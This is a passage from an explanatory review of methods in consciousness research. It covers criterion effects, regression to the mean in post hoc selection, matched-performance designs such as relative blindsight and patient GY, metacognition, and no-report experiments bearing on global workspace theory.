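This explanation doesn't fit the published averages very well. In the standard model, the values for the PAS experiment correspond to hit rates of about 89% and 58%. The criterion was therefore below the average signal in both sessions, and unseen trials should have changed at least as much as seen ones. Perhaps the shorter exposure made any change on unseen trials too small to detect, or the EEG activity was only loosely related to the evidence behind people's ratings. Either way, the effect of a criterion shift on a given experiment seems hard to predict, and therefore hard to correct for.

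The study's reviewers were mostly persuaded. One worried that unequal numbers of square and no-square trials could bias the decoding. The researchers replied that they had used the same classifiers and equal numbers of test trials for both conditions. The reviewer accepted this in the final round but suggested repeating the experiment with squares on half the trials or fewer. In an earlier round, the same reviewer had asked the researchers to decode the target's orientation as well as its presence, and they replied that they had no reports about the texture's orientation to sort by. Another reviewer had pointed out that they hadn't tested other awareness measures, and they replied that confidence ratings had shifted in the same way in their separate work.

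### The Perceptual Awareness Scale

Many researchers use the PAS because they hope people will choose 0 only when they have seen nothing, so that glimpses don't end up among the unseen trials. But when Fahrenfort and colleagues changed the fines, hits and false alarms rose or fell together at every level of the scale. Kristian Sandberg and Morten Overgaard, who have written about how to use the PAS, objected that this wasn't a normal use of it, since experimenters don't usually fine people for their ratings. The instructions had also told participants to press 0 only if they were completely convinced there was no square, which is a criterion based on certainty rather than experience.

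This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, since the criterion might move much less without fines. But it would probably still vary between experiments, because it depends on how often a target appears, how visible the targets are overall and how the experimenter words the question. Nobody has an independent way to check that a participant's 0 means "no experience".

Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, make other criticisms of the scale. It mostly measures whether people noticed a stimulus, but the experiment may depend on the stimulus's colour or shape. The scale's inventors collected separate ratings for colour, shape and position, but many later researchers ask for only one overall rating. Researchers also reword the levels from one experiment to the next, which in effect creates a new scale each time.

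Some evidence favours the PAS. Kiefer, Frühauf and Kammer (2023), in *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge*, carefully trained people to use it and then showed them two masked displays in a row. In one task participants said which display contained a word, and in another which word was in capitals, and then they rated visibility. The mask delay needed for a rating halfway between "nothing" and "a glimpse" was similar to the delay needed for 75% accuracy in detecting the word. Ratings and accuracy also agreed on the letter-case task, at a higher level of the scale. An earlier analysis by Sandberg and colleagues had found that PAS ratings rose only at longer exposures than accuracy did, but participants in that experiment had to answer quickly as well as accurately.

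These results don't conflict with the effect of fines. Trained people in a neutral setting may place their criterion near the point where their performance starts to improve, and still move it when mistakes are fined. Even if a scale's average threshold matches the objective one, the trials rated as clearer will tend to be those with a stronger signal.

Fahrenfort and colleagues discuss a task by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau in which people judge a grating in each of two intervals, though only one contains a grating, and bet on which judgement is more likely to be right. Because people compare the two intervals, they don't have to set a criterion for "seen". But Fahrenfort and colleagues suspect that the bet is just another objective test of which interval held the grating, and they conclude that subjective measures will remain in doubt until someone solves the criterion problem.

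### Regression to the mean

Sorting causes a further problem when researchers pick out unseen trials, or participants who seem unaware, and look for signs of unconscious processing. Because no measure of awareness is perfectly reliable, a very low score often comes partly from bad luck, and someone selected for a low score will probably do better on a second test. Shanks (2016) argues in *Regressive research* that this effect, called regression to the mean, could explain many reports of unconscious processing.

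The expected effect depends on the correlation r between awareness and performance across people. If both scores are in standard deviations from their group averages, then

expected performance = r × awareness

Suppose r is 0.2 and a researcher selects people who are 1 standard deviation below average on awareness. Their expected performance is only 0.2 standard deviations below average. If the whole group performs well above chance, the selected people probably will too, even if performance depends entirely on awareness.

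Shanks simulated 200 participants, giving each an awareness score and a priming score (how much a hidden stimulus sped up their responses). Both scores depended on the same single quantity, how much the person knew, with random error added separately to each. The model contained no unconscious knowledge, yet participants who scored at or below zero on awareness still showed 64 milliseconds of priming, compared with 101 for the whole group.

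The same thing happens with single trials. In another of his models, the person truly sees the stimulus on half the trials and misses it on the other half. Seeing it produces 100 milliseconds of priming, and missing it produces none. If reports were perfect, trials reported as unseen would show no priming. But if people call 31% of the stimuli they saw "unseen", and make the opposite mistake equally often, then they actually saw the stimulus on 31% of the trials they reported as unseen, and those reported-unseen trials show 31 milliseconds of priming on average.

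Shanks also tested the idea on real data from an experiment he ran with Andrea Smyth. Forty people searched for a letter T among L's, and they were faster when an arrangement repeated. Afterwards they had to say where the T had been in each repeated arrangement. Fourteen people were at or below chance in the first half of this test, yet their searches had sped up by 116 milliseconds. In the second half they improved by 8 percentage points on average, and only two did worse. They should have stayed at chance if they had truly been unaware.

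The best-known experiment Shanks criticizes is by Asael Sklar and colleagues, and it seemed to show unconscious arithmetic. They hid subtractions such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" and found that people then read out the correct answer faster than a wrong one. But 34 of the 42 participants scored above chance when asked about the hidden digits. The researchers excluded 25 people who were aware of the digits, and the other 17 showed about 15 milliseconds of priming. Shanks ran a simulation in which awareness and priming came from the same source, and it produced about 11 milliseconds of priming.

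Neither example is conclusive. When awareness and performance are positively correlated, regression predicts that people selected as unaware will perform a little worse than the whole group. In both experiments they did slightly better, scoring 116 milliseconds against the whole group's 81 in the search task and 15 against 11 in the arithmetic task, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Shanks notes that data consistent with regression don't rule out unconscious processing. Sklar, Ariel Goldstein and Ran Hassin disputed his criticism in 2021, which prompted a reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*.

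Shanks's main remedy is to measure awareness twice, using one measurement to select people and the other to check whether they were really unaware. The two measurements could come from the odd and even trials of the same test. In *Avoiding pitfalls*, Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021) propose selecting people only when a Bayes factor gives positive evidence that they lack the knowledge, since a non-significant score may just mean there was too little data.

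Schmidt and colleagues want researchers to give up post hoc selection, even when people's reports are reliable. Suppose someone can tell two stimuli apart with a d′ of 3, and so is right 93% of the time. On about 7% of trials, noise will still leave the evidence within a quarter of a standard deviation of the midpoint between the two. The person may honestly say they have no idea on those trials, but selecting them doesn't make an easy discrimination impossible. Schmidt and colleagues would rather vary the stimulus and see whether awareness and performance change in opposite directions. With some masks, for example, lengthening the delay before the mask makes the first stimulus harder to identify but increases its priming effect, so people's ability to identify it can't explain the priming.

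### Subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli

Stein and colleagues compared unseen trials with a condition in which people couldn't do the task. They scanned 43 people with fMRI while showing each face or house for 16.7 milliseconds between two masks. On half the trials, the masks' contrast rose after every "visible" response and fell after every "invisible" one, so that the two responses would be about equally common. On the rest, the masks were either so faint that the picture was easy to see or at full contrast, which hid it completely.

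With full-contrast masks, d′ was 0.02. A Bayesian analysis favoured chance performance over above-chance performance by about four to one, which is moderate evidence. The researchers had set the contrast in advance and used all the trials, so they didn't have to select trials or people with low awareness scores.

To find out what information each brain area carried, the researchers compared its pattern of activity with its patterns for clearly visible faces and houses. When people could see the pictures, the patterns distinguished faces from houses better in higher visual areas than in primary visual cortex. The same was true of pictures that people merely reported as invisible. When the pictures were objectively invisible, the patterns still carried some information about the category, but it did not reliably increase from lower to higher areas.

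A researcher who relied on reports would therefore conclude that unconscious processing reaches areas specialised for faces and places, while one who required chance performance would conclude that it is much more limited. Part of the difference must come from the masks, whose contrast averaged about 12% when people reported seeing nothing and 100% when they performed at chance. How readily each person said "visible" may also have contributed, but the researchers couldn't measure this because every trial included a picture.

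### Testing GWT with sorted trials

GWT predicts strong late activity on seen trials and little on unseen ones. Sorting trials by report tends to produce this pattern even if the theory is wrong, because seen trials have a stronger internal signal and end in a different decision, so finding the pattern is fairly weak evidence for GWT. Failing to find it in a well-powered experiment would be stronger evidence against GWT, since both the confounds and the workspace should increase late activity on seen trials.

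Stein and colleagues found something close to such a failure. Frontal and parietal areas responded differently to visible and invisible pictures, but they found no more information in prefrontal cortex about whether the picture was a face or a house on trials people called visible than on trials they called invisible. If prefrontal neurons broadcast what a person sees, some of that extra information should be there. However, fMRI patterns may be too coarse to pick it up. The researchers also took their reference patterns from a different task, to avoid measuring activity related to the response. If prefrontal cortex represents faces differently in different tasks, this precaution would have hidden the information.

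The effects of fines don't count against ignition. If the workspace either ignites or doesn't, and people sometimes misreport which happened, a strict criterion will put more ignited trials in the unseen group and leave fewer non-ignited trials in the seen group. Late activity will then rise in both groups, as it would with a graded signal. Misreports could also explain the small P3 that Del Cul and colleagues found for unseen digits, which would otherwise look like a problem for GWT.

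Comparing sorted averages also cannot show whether ignition is all-or-none, because in the worked example a single bell curve produced two groups whose averages were 1.65 standard deviations apart.

On false alarms, people report a stimulus that isn't there. If late activity is strong on false alarms and weak on misses, it can't simply be a response to what was on the screen. But it could still follow the strength of the internal signal rather than awareness. In the worked example, with a criterion of 1.5, the internal response averages 1.94 on false alarms and only 0.49 on misses. Experimenters also need a great many empty trials to collect enough false alarms, and Fahrenfort and colleagues had too few false alarms to analyse under the strict criterion.

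## Experiments that match performance and let awareness differ

When researchers sort identical trials by report, the seen trials have a stronger internal signal. To avoid this, they can look for two conditions in which people do the task equally well but say "seen" more often in one. In this matched-performance design, they keep every trial, right or wrong, and compare the averages of the two conditions.

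Conditions that match performance but differ in awareness are hard to find, because most changes that make a shape easier to see also make it easier to identify. Some researchers have instead run ordinary experiments and tried to equalise performance afterwards.

### Equalising performance afterwards

The simplest way is to discard the wrong answers, which leaves 100% accuracy on both seen and unseen trials. But the signal still differs. Suppose someone has to tell diamonds from squares with a d′ of 1. Positive evidence favours a diamond and negative evidence a square, so diamonds average 0.5 and squares −0.5. The person answers "diamond" when the evidence is above 0, and reports awareness when it is beyond 2 in either direction. Morales and colleagues used these values in their 2015 simulations. The standard model then divides the diamond trials like this:

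| Diamond trials | Share of trials | Average evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, correct | 6.7% | 2.44 |
| Unseen, correct | 62.5% | 0.86 |
| Unseen, wrong | 30.2% | −0.61 |
| Seen, wrong | 0.6% | −2.32 |

With the errors gone, the evidence is still nearly three times as strong on seen trials as on unseen ones.

Dominique Lamy, Moti Salti and Yair Bar-Haim tried a more careful version in 2009. Their participants looked at a grid of tilted lines and chose which quarter of it contained a small square of lines at a steeper tilt. They then said whether they had seen the square or guessed. When they were correct, the P3 was larger if they had seen the square. Because some of the correct unseen answers must have been lucky, the researchers estimated how many. A pure guess among four options is wrong three times in four, so every three errors imply about one lucky guess. They assumed that the EEG on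 a lucky guess looks like the EEG on an error, and removed its contribution:

corrected response = (unseen correct − q × unseen wrong) / (1 − q)

where q is the proportion of correct unseen answers that were lucky. The P3 difference survived. Dehaene later called it a "remarkable feat" to have kept both the stimulus and performance the same.

Morales and colleagues object that this correction relies on the all-or-none view of processing in high threshold theory. If evidence is continuous, a correct unseen trial usually has a weaker signal than a correct seen one, whether or not luck was involved. The example above has only two options, so each error implies one lucky guess and q is 0.48. If the brain's response is proportional to the size of the evidence, the correction raises the unseen average from 0.86 to 1.09, still far below the seen average of 2.44. The correction also barely changed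 the real EEG results. Participants sometimes said they had seen the square but chose the wrong quarter, which shouldn't happen if seeing requires successful processing.

Morales and colleagues instead propose using signal detection theory to estimate how much stronger the signal was on seen trials. *The Strength of the Mind* (Morales Ladrón de Guevara, 2018) gives the equations, which involve four steps.

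1. Estimate the awareness criterion from the proportions of trials that are seen and correct (C) and seen and wrong (I), as −[z(C) + z(I)] / 2. In the example, z(C) is −1.5 and z(I) is −2.5, which gives the right answer of 2.
2. Calculate the average evidence on each side of that criterion, here 0.86 and 2.44.
3. Multiply the brain response on unseen trials by the ratio of the two averages, here about 2.85, at every moment of the recording.
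4. Subtract the result from the response on seen trials, and attribute whatever is left to awareness.

Morales and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials and added an extra wave only to the seen ones. Their method recovered that wave and little else, while the Lamy group's method also left a large early response unrelated to awareness.

However, Morales and colleagues built their simulation so that the brain response was proportional to the evidence. Real EEG also includes responses to things other than the target, such as the mask, and multiplying everything by 2.85 exaggerates those too. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that both corrections would fail if awareness changed neural activity nonlinearly, which is what happens in ignition according to GWT. A late response that survived the correction could therefore be ignition, but it could equally be an ordinary response that grows faster than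 the evidence. The correction also would not remove activity from remembering the target or preparing an answer.

Another statistical control removes differences in the stimulus. In the faces-and-houses experiment, Stein and colleagues controlled for the mask's contrast on each trial, attributing to contrast any effect it shared with visibility. Higher visual areas still distinguished faces from houses better when people reported seeing them. This method controls cautiously for stimulus strength, but it doesn't control for internal noise. Morales and colleagues themselves think matching performance in the experiment is the best available method.

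### Two mask delays with equal accuracy

Experimenters can match performance while letting awareness differ by using a type of masking called metacontrast. The mask appears slightly after the target and fits around its outline without covering it. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* reports that the target is usually hardest to see at delays between 20 and 100 milliseconds, and easier to see at shorter and longer delays. Accuracy also dips and recovers as the delay increases, so the experimenter can choose one delay on each side of the dip where people are equally accurate.

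Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, used delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds. Participants said whether the target was a square or a diamond, and then whether they had seen it or guessed. They were about equally accurate at the two delays, but at the shorter delay they more often said they had guessed. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight" because awareness differed between the conditions but was not absent in either.

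During fMRI, only the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active at the longer delay. Bownds (2006), in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*, reports Lau and Passingham's finding that parietal activity didn't differ significantly even at liberal statistical thresholds. When they compared correct with incorrect trials, they found a much wider network that included ventral prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal cortex. It resembled the network that earlier researchers had associated with consciousness. Lau and Passingham suggested that some of the parietal activity in earlier experiments had reflected performance.

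That is plausible, but their comparison of correct and incorrect trials can't establish it. People tend to be aware of the target more often when they answer correctly, so the wider network could reflect awareness as well as performance.

The missing parietal difference is also weaker evidence against GWT than it looks. According to Morales and colleagues, the proportion of trials on which people reported seeing the target differed by only about 10 percentage points between the two delays. If the workspace ignites on every seen trial and on no unseen trial, the average difference in brain activity between the delays would be about a tenth as large as the difference between seen and unseen trials. An fMRI experiment could easily miss a difference that small in parietal cortex.

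### Disputes over relative blindsight

The behavioural result seems reliable. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication, by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016, and records it as successful. Other researchers have reproduced the difference in reported awareness but explained it in other ways.

Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012 that people were judging different things at the two delays. Independent work supports this idea. *The effects of spatial and temporal cueing on metacontrast masking* describes how people perceive the target and mask as a single object at delays up to about 60 milliseconds. Someone might work out from this combined image that the target was a diamond, yet say they guessed because they never saw a separate diamond. At the longer delay they would be more likely to see two things, one after the other. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis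 of object perception* reports that the delay at which masking is strongest depends on which aspect of the target people judge. When Jannati and Di Lollo had people base their answers on the same attribute at both delays, accuracy was still equal but the difference in awareness disappeared.

In *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi attribute the effect to response bias. In their replication, the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a two-alternative task that removes bias, and when they varied the criterion for awareness. They also found no relative blindsight when they used confidence ratings to estimate performance and awareness without bias.

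Bias matters because equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity. Someone with a d′ of 1.5 and no preference between squares and diamonds will be right 77% of the time. Someone with a d′ of 2 will have the same accuracy if their criterion is 0.8 standard deviations from neutral, because a strong preference for answering "square" makes them miss many of the diamonds. If bias differed between the delays in the original experiment, people may have been more sensitive at the longer one. The prefrontal difference could then come from a difference in sensitivity, which the design was meant to remove.

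A defender can reply that a shift in criterion sometimes changes what people experience, as Michel and Lau argue about blindsight, but that wouldn't explain why the effect disappeared once people judged the same attribute. These criticisms make it risky to rely heavily on the fMRI result. It came from a small difference in reports, and the successful replication tested behaviour but not brain activity.

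### Raising signal and noise together

Experimenters can also match performance by strengthening both the signal and the noise. Accuracy depends on their ratio, but confidence often depends more on the total evidence. In *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, Morales and colleagues give an example with two stimuli. In condition A, the evidence averages −1 for one stimulus and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. In condition B, all these numbers double. In both conditions, the person feels confident when the evidence is above 2 or below −2.

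| | d′ | Accuracy | Confident trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Condition B | 2 | 84% | 52% |

The averages are two standard deviations apart in each condition, so the stimuli are equally hard to distinguish. But the evidence in B is more spread out and passes the fixed cut-off for confidence more than three times as often.

Ai Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau tried to match performance while letting awareness differ in a 2015 study with moving dots. A fixed proportion of the dots moved together to the left or right and the others moved at random. When there were more dots in total, people were more confident about the direction but no more accurate. Jason Samaha and colleagues found the same with striped patterns in visual noise when they raised the contrast of both in proportion.

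The example works only if the person uses the same cut-off in both conditions. Mixing the conditions from trial to trial makes this more likely, because people find it difficult to change their cut-off so often. Even then, the cut-off is 2 standard deviations of the noise from zero in condition A and only 1 in condition B. The data are therefore the same as those from someone whose evidence never changed but who became more willing to express confidence. To decide between these explanations, researchers need some independent reason to think that the evidence grew.

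The design may also leave detection performance unmatched. Suppose a blank screen produces evidence with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the person says "something is there" whenever the evidence is beyond 2 in either direction. They will say so on about 5% of blank trials, 16% of trials in condition A and 52% in condition B. So B's stimuli are much easier to detect than A's, even though people can't tell them apart any better. Morales and colleagues call abilities that the experimenter hasn't measured "latent" tasks. Detection is an especially awkward one, because asking whether someone saw the stimulus sounds a lot like asking whether they detected it.

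### The positive-evidence effect

People's confidence in a choice depends heavily on the evidence for it, and they tend to underweight the evidence against it, which is called the positive-evidence effect. For example, the evidence for a left tilt might be 3 and the evidence for a right tilt 1 on one trial, and 5 and 3 on another. The difference is 2 on both trials, so with equal noise the choice is equally difficult. Someone who judges confidence only from the evidence for the chosen answer will be more confident on the second trial.

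Koizumi and colleagues used this effect in further experiments. They laid two striped patterns over each other, one tilted left and one right, and added visual noise. Participants reported the tilt of the stronger pattern. The experimenters adjusted the contrasts of the patterns and the noise to keep accuracy about the same while varying the strength of both patterns. Confidence was higher when both patterns were stronger, rising on a four-point scale from about 2.0 to 2.3 at one level of accuracy and from about 2.3 to 2.5 at another.

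These designs remove a difference in performance but introduce a difference in the stimulus. More dots or more contrast could increase activity in visual areas whether or not the person becomes more aware. With overlapping patterns, the experimenter can keep total contrast constant by reducing the noise. But the two tilts may prompt conflicting responses, and resolving the conflict could itself activate prefrontal cortex.

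Morales and colleagues accept that every comparison must have some such flaw, since something has to make awareness differ. They suggest combining experiments with different flaws and looking for brain activity common to all of them. If one experiment has identical stimuli but unequal performance, and another has equal performance but different stimuli, neither flaw alone can produce activity in both. An area could still respond to each flaw separately, as visual cortex might respond both to a better signal and to higher contrast. Overlap would therefore be good evidence about awareness only in areas unlikely to respond to either flaw.

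### GY's sighted and blind fields

In the patient GY, experimenters can create a much larger difference in awareness. In 2011 Navindra Persaud, Lau and others showed him low-contrast stimuli in his normal left visual field and high-contrast stimuli in his blind right field, choosing the contrasts so that he could discriminate equally well on both sides. His prefrontal and parietal cortices were still more active for stimuli in the normal field.

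This result is more convincing because the stimuli in the normal field had lower contrast. An area that just responded more to stronger stimuli would have shown the opposite pattern. Awareness probably also differed a great deal between his two fields. In the matched experiment that Michel and Lau describe, that difference was about four times as large as the one between Lau and Passingham's mask delays.

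This evidence is limited because it comes from one person, GY, whose two visual fields differ in more than awareness. Signals from his blind field have to reach the rest of the cortex without most of the primary visual cortex that would normally process them. Their route might be good enough for a simple choice but deliver little to prefrontal cortex. *A little history goes a long way* proposes a similar explanation for why blindsight patients lack awareness. But a weak connection could reduce prefrontal activity even if that activity had no role in awareness. A commentary in Discover also points out that nobody knows which of the activated areas were directly linked to awareness.

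GY also judged his own accuracy better in the normal field. Persaud and colleagues thought this ability might explain the extra prefrontal and parietal activity, and other researchers have since tried to change the ability directly.

### Metacognitive sensitivity and prefrontal cortex

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Two people could each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly and feel confident about 60 of their answers. One is confident about 56 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The other is confident about 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, which is 60% of each kind. They have the same accuracy and average confidence, but only the first person's confidence helps predict which answers are right.

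Researchers often measure this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. If someone's meta-d′ is lower than their d′, their confidence ratings poorly reflect the information behind their choices.

In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. Metacognitive sensitivity fell on a visual task, while accuracy stayed about the same. Daniel Bor and colleagues tried to replicate the finding in 2017 but found no impairment after excluding participants whose data gave unstable estimates of metacognitive sensitivity. In a 2018 reply, Eugene Ruby, Maniscalco and Megan Peters argued that these exclusions had mainly reduced the study's power to detect an effect. Even if they were right, the question would remain open, and settling it would require a larger replication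 with the exclusion criteria set in advance.

Studies of patients with brain damage provide better evidence. Morales and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Stephen Fleming and others, in which patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex had lower metacognitive sensitivity on a visual task than healthy people and patients with temporal-lobe damage. All the groups performed the task equally well. Maniscalco and Lau report a similar effect in healthy participants who had to do a second task at the same time.

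It isn't clear how much this has to do with awareness. The two people in the example might see equally clearly, with one of them worse at judging when to trust what they see. Conversely, GY's confidence tracks his accuracy better than chance in his blind field, even though he says he sees nothing there. The stimulation and lesion results therefore suggest that prefrontal cortex helps people evaluate what they perceive, but are much weaker evidence that it makes perception conscious.

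*A little history goes a long way* describes an older monkey experiment with a more drastic effect. Nakamura and Mishkin removed the frontal and parietal cortex on one side of the brain and cut off visual input to the same areas on the other side. The animals behaved as if they were blind, although their visual cortex was intact. GWT would predict this if those areas were necessary for broadcasting. But the monkeys had also lost the ability to use vision, so performance was very far from matched.

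### Looking for performance without awareness

Matching performance would be most informative if people in one condition were completely unaware of the stimulus but could still do the task. Lau and Passingham's participants reported some awareness at both delays, and Koizumi's had intermediate confidence throughout. Such comparisons may show what makes an experience clearer without showing what makes a stimulus conscious at all.

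Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, looked for the stronger case in healthy people. They describe an informal survey in which 94% of respondents believed in subliminal perception, though 64% didn't think anyone had convincingly shown that people can discriminate a stimulus without being aware of it. They used the two-interval betting task that Fahrenfort and colleagues later discussed. Nine people each completed about 2,600 trials, judging the tilt of a striped patch. Both intervals contained a rapid series of masks, but only one contained a patch.

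Accuracy on the empty interval could only be 50%, so a person with any insight into the difference should bet on the other one. If people could discriminate without awareness, they should have judged the tilt correctly more than half the time but bet at random over some range of contrasts.

Peters and Lau found no such range. As soon as people could judge the tilt above chance, they also bet above chance. When the researchers asked which patch was more visible instead of which judgement felt more reliable, they got the same result. Three participants learned that one interval was always empty and repeated the task with feedback, but they still behaved the same way.

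At the contrast where people judged the tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet on the correct interval only 69% of the time. Even an ideal observer would show this gap, because noise in only one interval affects the tilt judgement, whereas the bet depends on comparing two noisy intervals, and sometimes the empty one produces stronger evidence.

To test for a smaller loss of insight, the researchers added random noise to the model's bets. On average, the model explained 56.5% of the variance in people's behaviour without added noise, and 56.3%, 55.5% and 53.9% as the noise increased. The trend was statistically reliable, but the first drop was only 0.2 percentage points, and a little noise slightly improved the fit for two of the nine people. The experiment makes a wide range of performance without awareness unlikely, but it can't rule out a narrow one.

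Peters and Lau conclude that if people can discriminate a stimulus, they probably have some conscious experience of it. They don't rule out other unconscious effects, such as priming. But if Fahrenfort and colleagues are right about the bet, the experiment shows only that two objective tasks have the same threshold. The same objection applies to the visibility version, because asking which patch is more visible is close to asking which interval contains a patch.

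Global workspace theory can easily accommodate the result. If deliberate choices generally depend on broadcast information, people shouldn't be able to make them well without awareness. But a single graded signal that feeds both the choice and the bet would produce the same data without a workspace.

### Prefrontal differences and rival theories

Both GWT and higher-order theories predict that prefrontal activity will differ with awareness even when performance is equal. GWT predicts this because prefrontal cortex is a major part of the workspace. Higher-order theories hold that a perception becomes conscious when the brain also represents that it is having that perception, and their defenders usually locate this further representation in prefrontal cortex.

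Higher-order theories more naturally explain how awareness can differ when accuracy is equal. In these theories, sensory processing determines how well people do the task, and a later evaluation of that processing determines whether they feel they saw anything. The models that worked best in Maniscalco and Lau's comparison for their metacontrast data had this structure. Morales Ladrón de Guevara interprets the broader evidence similarly, and argues that the difference between conscious and unconscious processing is probably subtle and specialised. If so, unequal performance would explain much of the large, brain-wide differences in the masking experiments.

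The extent of the activity could help separate the theories. If consciousness depended on a local evaluation, one would expect activity in a single prefrontal area, as in Lau and Passingham's experiment. GWT requires the information to reach many areas, so GY's prefrontal and parietal activity fits it better. Neither result is decisive, because the first experiment could have missed weak activity elsewhere and GY's brain was damaged. Testing what the activity represents would be more useful. If awareness rises because broadcasting increases, researchers should be able to decode the target's shape better from several distant areas in the condition with more awareness, including areas that play no part in judging one's own perception.

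### Equal performance as a problem for the workspace

If broadcasting information helps people use it, it is odd that they can be more aware of a target without doing any better. A reasonable first reply from proponents of GWT is that something else may have compensated for the lower awareness. Suppose people are right on 95% of seen trials and 60% of unseen ones. If they see the target on 60% of trials at one delay and 50% at a shorter one, their accuracy will be 81% and 77.5%. Accuracy on unseen trials at the shorter delay only has to rise from 60% to 67% to close this gap. The combined image of target and mask at short delays might help that much.

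The same reasoning applies to GY with larger numbers. Michel and Lau cite awareness rates of 43% in his normal field and 3% in his blind field. If he were right on 95% of seen trials in both fields and on 60% of unseen trials in the normal field, his accuracy on unseen trials in the blind field would have to be about 74% for overall performance to match. That is a lot of unconscious processing, but the experimenters gave the blind field the stronger stimulus. They chose the contrasts to make performance equal, so the equality can't show that awareness contributes nothing. The matching may also have removed some of awareness's contribution, an objection that would apply to every design of this kind.

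But this reply requires unconscious processing to be good enough for the task. Pressing one key for a diamond and another for a square is an arbitrary rule that the participant learned a few minutes earlier, so it seems like the sort of new combination that should need broadcasting. A defender could say that the person was conscious of the instructions, and that following them set up a temporary route from shape to key, so later shapes could trigger the keypress without entering the workspace. This seems possible, but it means that accuracy on a simple, repeated choice is a poor measure of what the workspace does.

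A fairer test would match performance on the simple choice and then check whether greater awareness helps people do something more demanding with the same information. Koizumi and colleagues came close to this by using the tilt of their striped patterns to signal whether people should respond or hold back, or which of two tasks they should prepare for. The patterns that made people more confident did not help them in either case.

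GWT seems to predict some benefit here, so the result counts against it a little. But Morales and colleagues point out that the benefit might have been too small to detect, or might appear only at higher or lower levels of confidence. Confidence rose by at most 0.3 points on a four-point scale, and people in both conditions probably saw the patterns well enough to use them.

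## Experiments that remove or vary the report and the task

Matching performance doesn't remove the task-demand confound, because people can still judge, name and remember a stimulus they have seen but not one they have missed. These activities can start within a few hundred milliseconds, about when GWT predicts ignition, and they probably involve prefrontal and parietal cortex, so they are easy to mistake for ignition.

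Asking for a key press on every trial matches seen and unseen trials for movement, but not for every task demand. Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014), in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, point out that people who answer "unseen" still have to make a decision and press a key, but have no image to hold in memory or consult. Michel adds that asking for a report can affect processing before the experience, and cites an experiment by Overgaard in which the request changed early perceptual processing. So looking only at early brain responses may not solve the problem either.

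In a no-report paradigm, the experimenter infers awareness without asking for a report on the critical trials. The evidence might come from a questionnaire afterwards, eye movements, or reports people gave about the same stimuli in another session. All of these are less direct than asking people what they have just seen.

### Noticed shapes that don't matter

Pitts and colleagues analysed EEG recordings from an experiment they had first published in 2012. Thirty-two people watched a grid of 400 short white lines with a ring of red disks around it. The lines kept changing direction, and for 300 milliseconds at a time they formed a square (on 40% of trials), a diamond (10%) or another random pattern (50%).

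The experiment used the same display in three phases. In phases 1 and 2, people looked for an occasional dim disk in the ring. Half of them didn't notice the squares during phase 1. This failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else is called inattentional blindness. A questionnaire after phase 1 asked about the shapes, and in phase 2 everybody noticed the squares. In phase 3, people looked for diamonds, so the shapes became relevant to the task. The squares were never targets and never required a key press.

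The researchers measured the P3 and gamma activity (fast oscillations, here at 30 to 40 cycles per second). Earlier researchers had treated both as evidence for GWT. The table gives the difference, in microvolts, between the responses to squares and to random patterns.

| | P3, people blind in phase 1 | P3, people who noticed in phase 1 | Gamma, blind in phase 1 | Gamma, noticed in phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
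| Phase 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Phase 2 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Phase 3 | 3.06 | 4.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Only the differences in phase 3 were statistically significant. People who had not noticed the squares in phase 1 became aware of them in phase 2 without any clear P3 or gamma activity. Their awareness came instead with an earlier negative wave over the back of the head, at about 200 to 300 milliseconds. This wave occurred whenever people were aware of the squares, whether or not the squares mattered to the task.

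The questionnaire showed that people had noticed squares during phase 2, but not how many of the 240 they had seen. Because they were still attending to the ring, they may have seen only a few, which would make the average P3 small. Pitts and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 20 people and no ring. Rectangles and patches of red lines appeared in the same part of the screen, and people judged either the rectangles or the number of patches. They had seen examples of both beforehand.

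When people were judging rectangles, the P3 was 6.45 microvolts for rectangles and 2.04 for random lines. When they were judging colour, it was 1.49 for rectangles and 1.36 for random lines. The published statistics are compatible with a small P3 to irrelevant rectangles, but probably no more than about an eighth of the size of the P3 to relevant ones. Irrelevant rectangles still produced slightly more gamma activity than random lines. This difference was statistically significant, but only about a third as large as when the rectangles were relevant.

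In a third experiment, all the shapes were relevant but some looked more like the target than others. The P3 was 10.51 microvolts for the target, 4.49 for the same shape turned the other way and 3.14 for other shapes. Gamma activity was about the same for all the shapes. Only the target required a key press, but the P3 also differed among the other shapes, which suggests that it depends on how closely a stimulus matches what people are looking for.

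These results are strong evidence that people can be aware of something without producing a normal P3b. The P3b might still be useful for detecting consciousness in patients who can't communicate, because the results don't show that it can occur without awareness. The results also don't refute global workspace theory. Pitts and colleagues suggest that the earlier negative wave could reflect entry into the workspace, since people must have kept some information about the squares to describe them later. But a defender of the theory who takes this view can no longer treat the P3b as the mark of ignition, which was an assumption of the arguments from masking and the attentional blink.

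### Masked faces without a report

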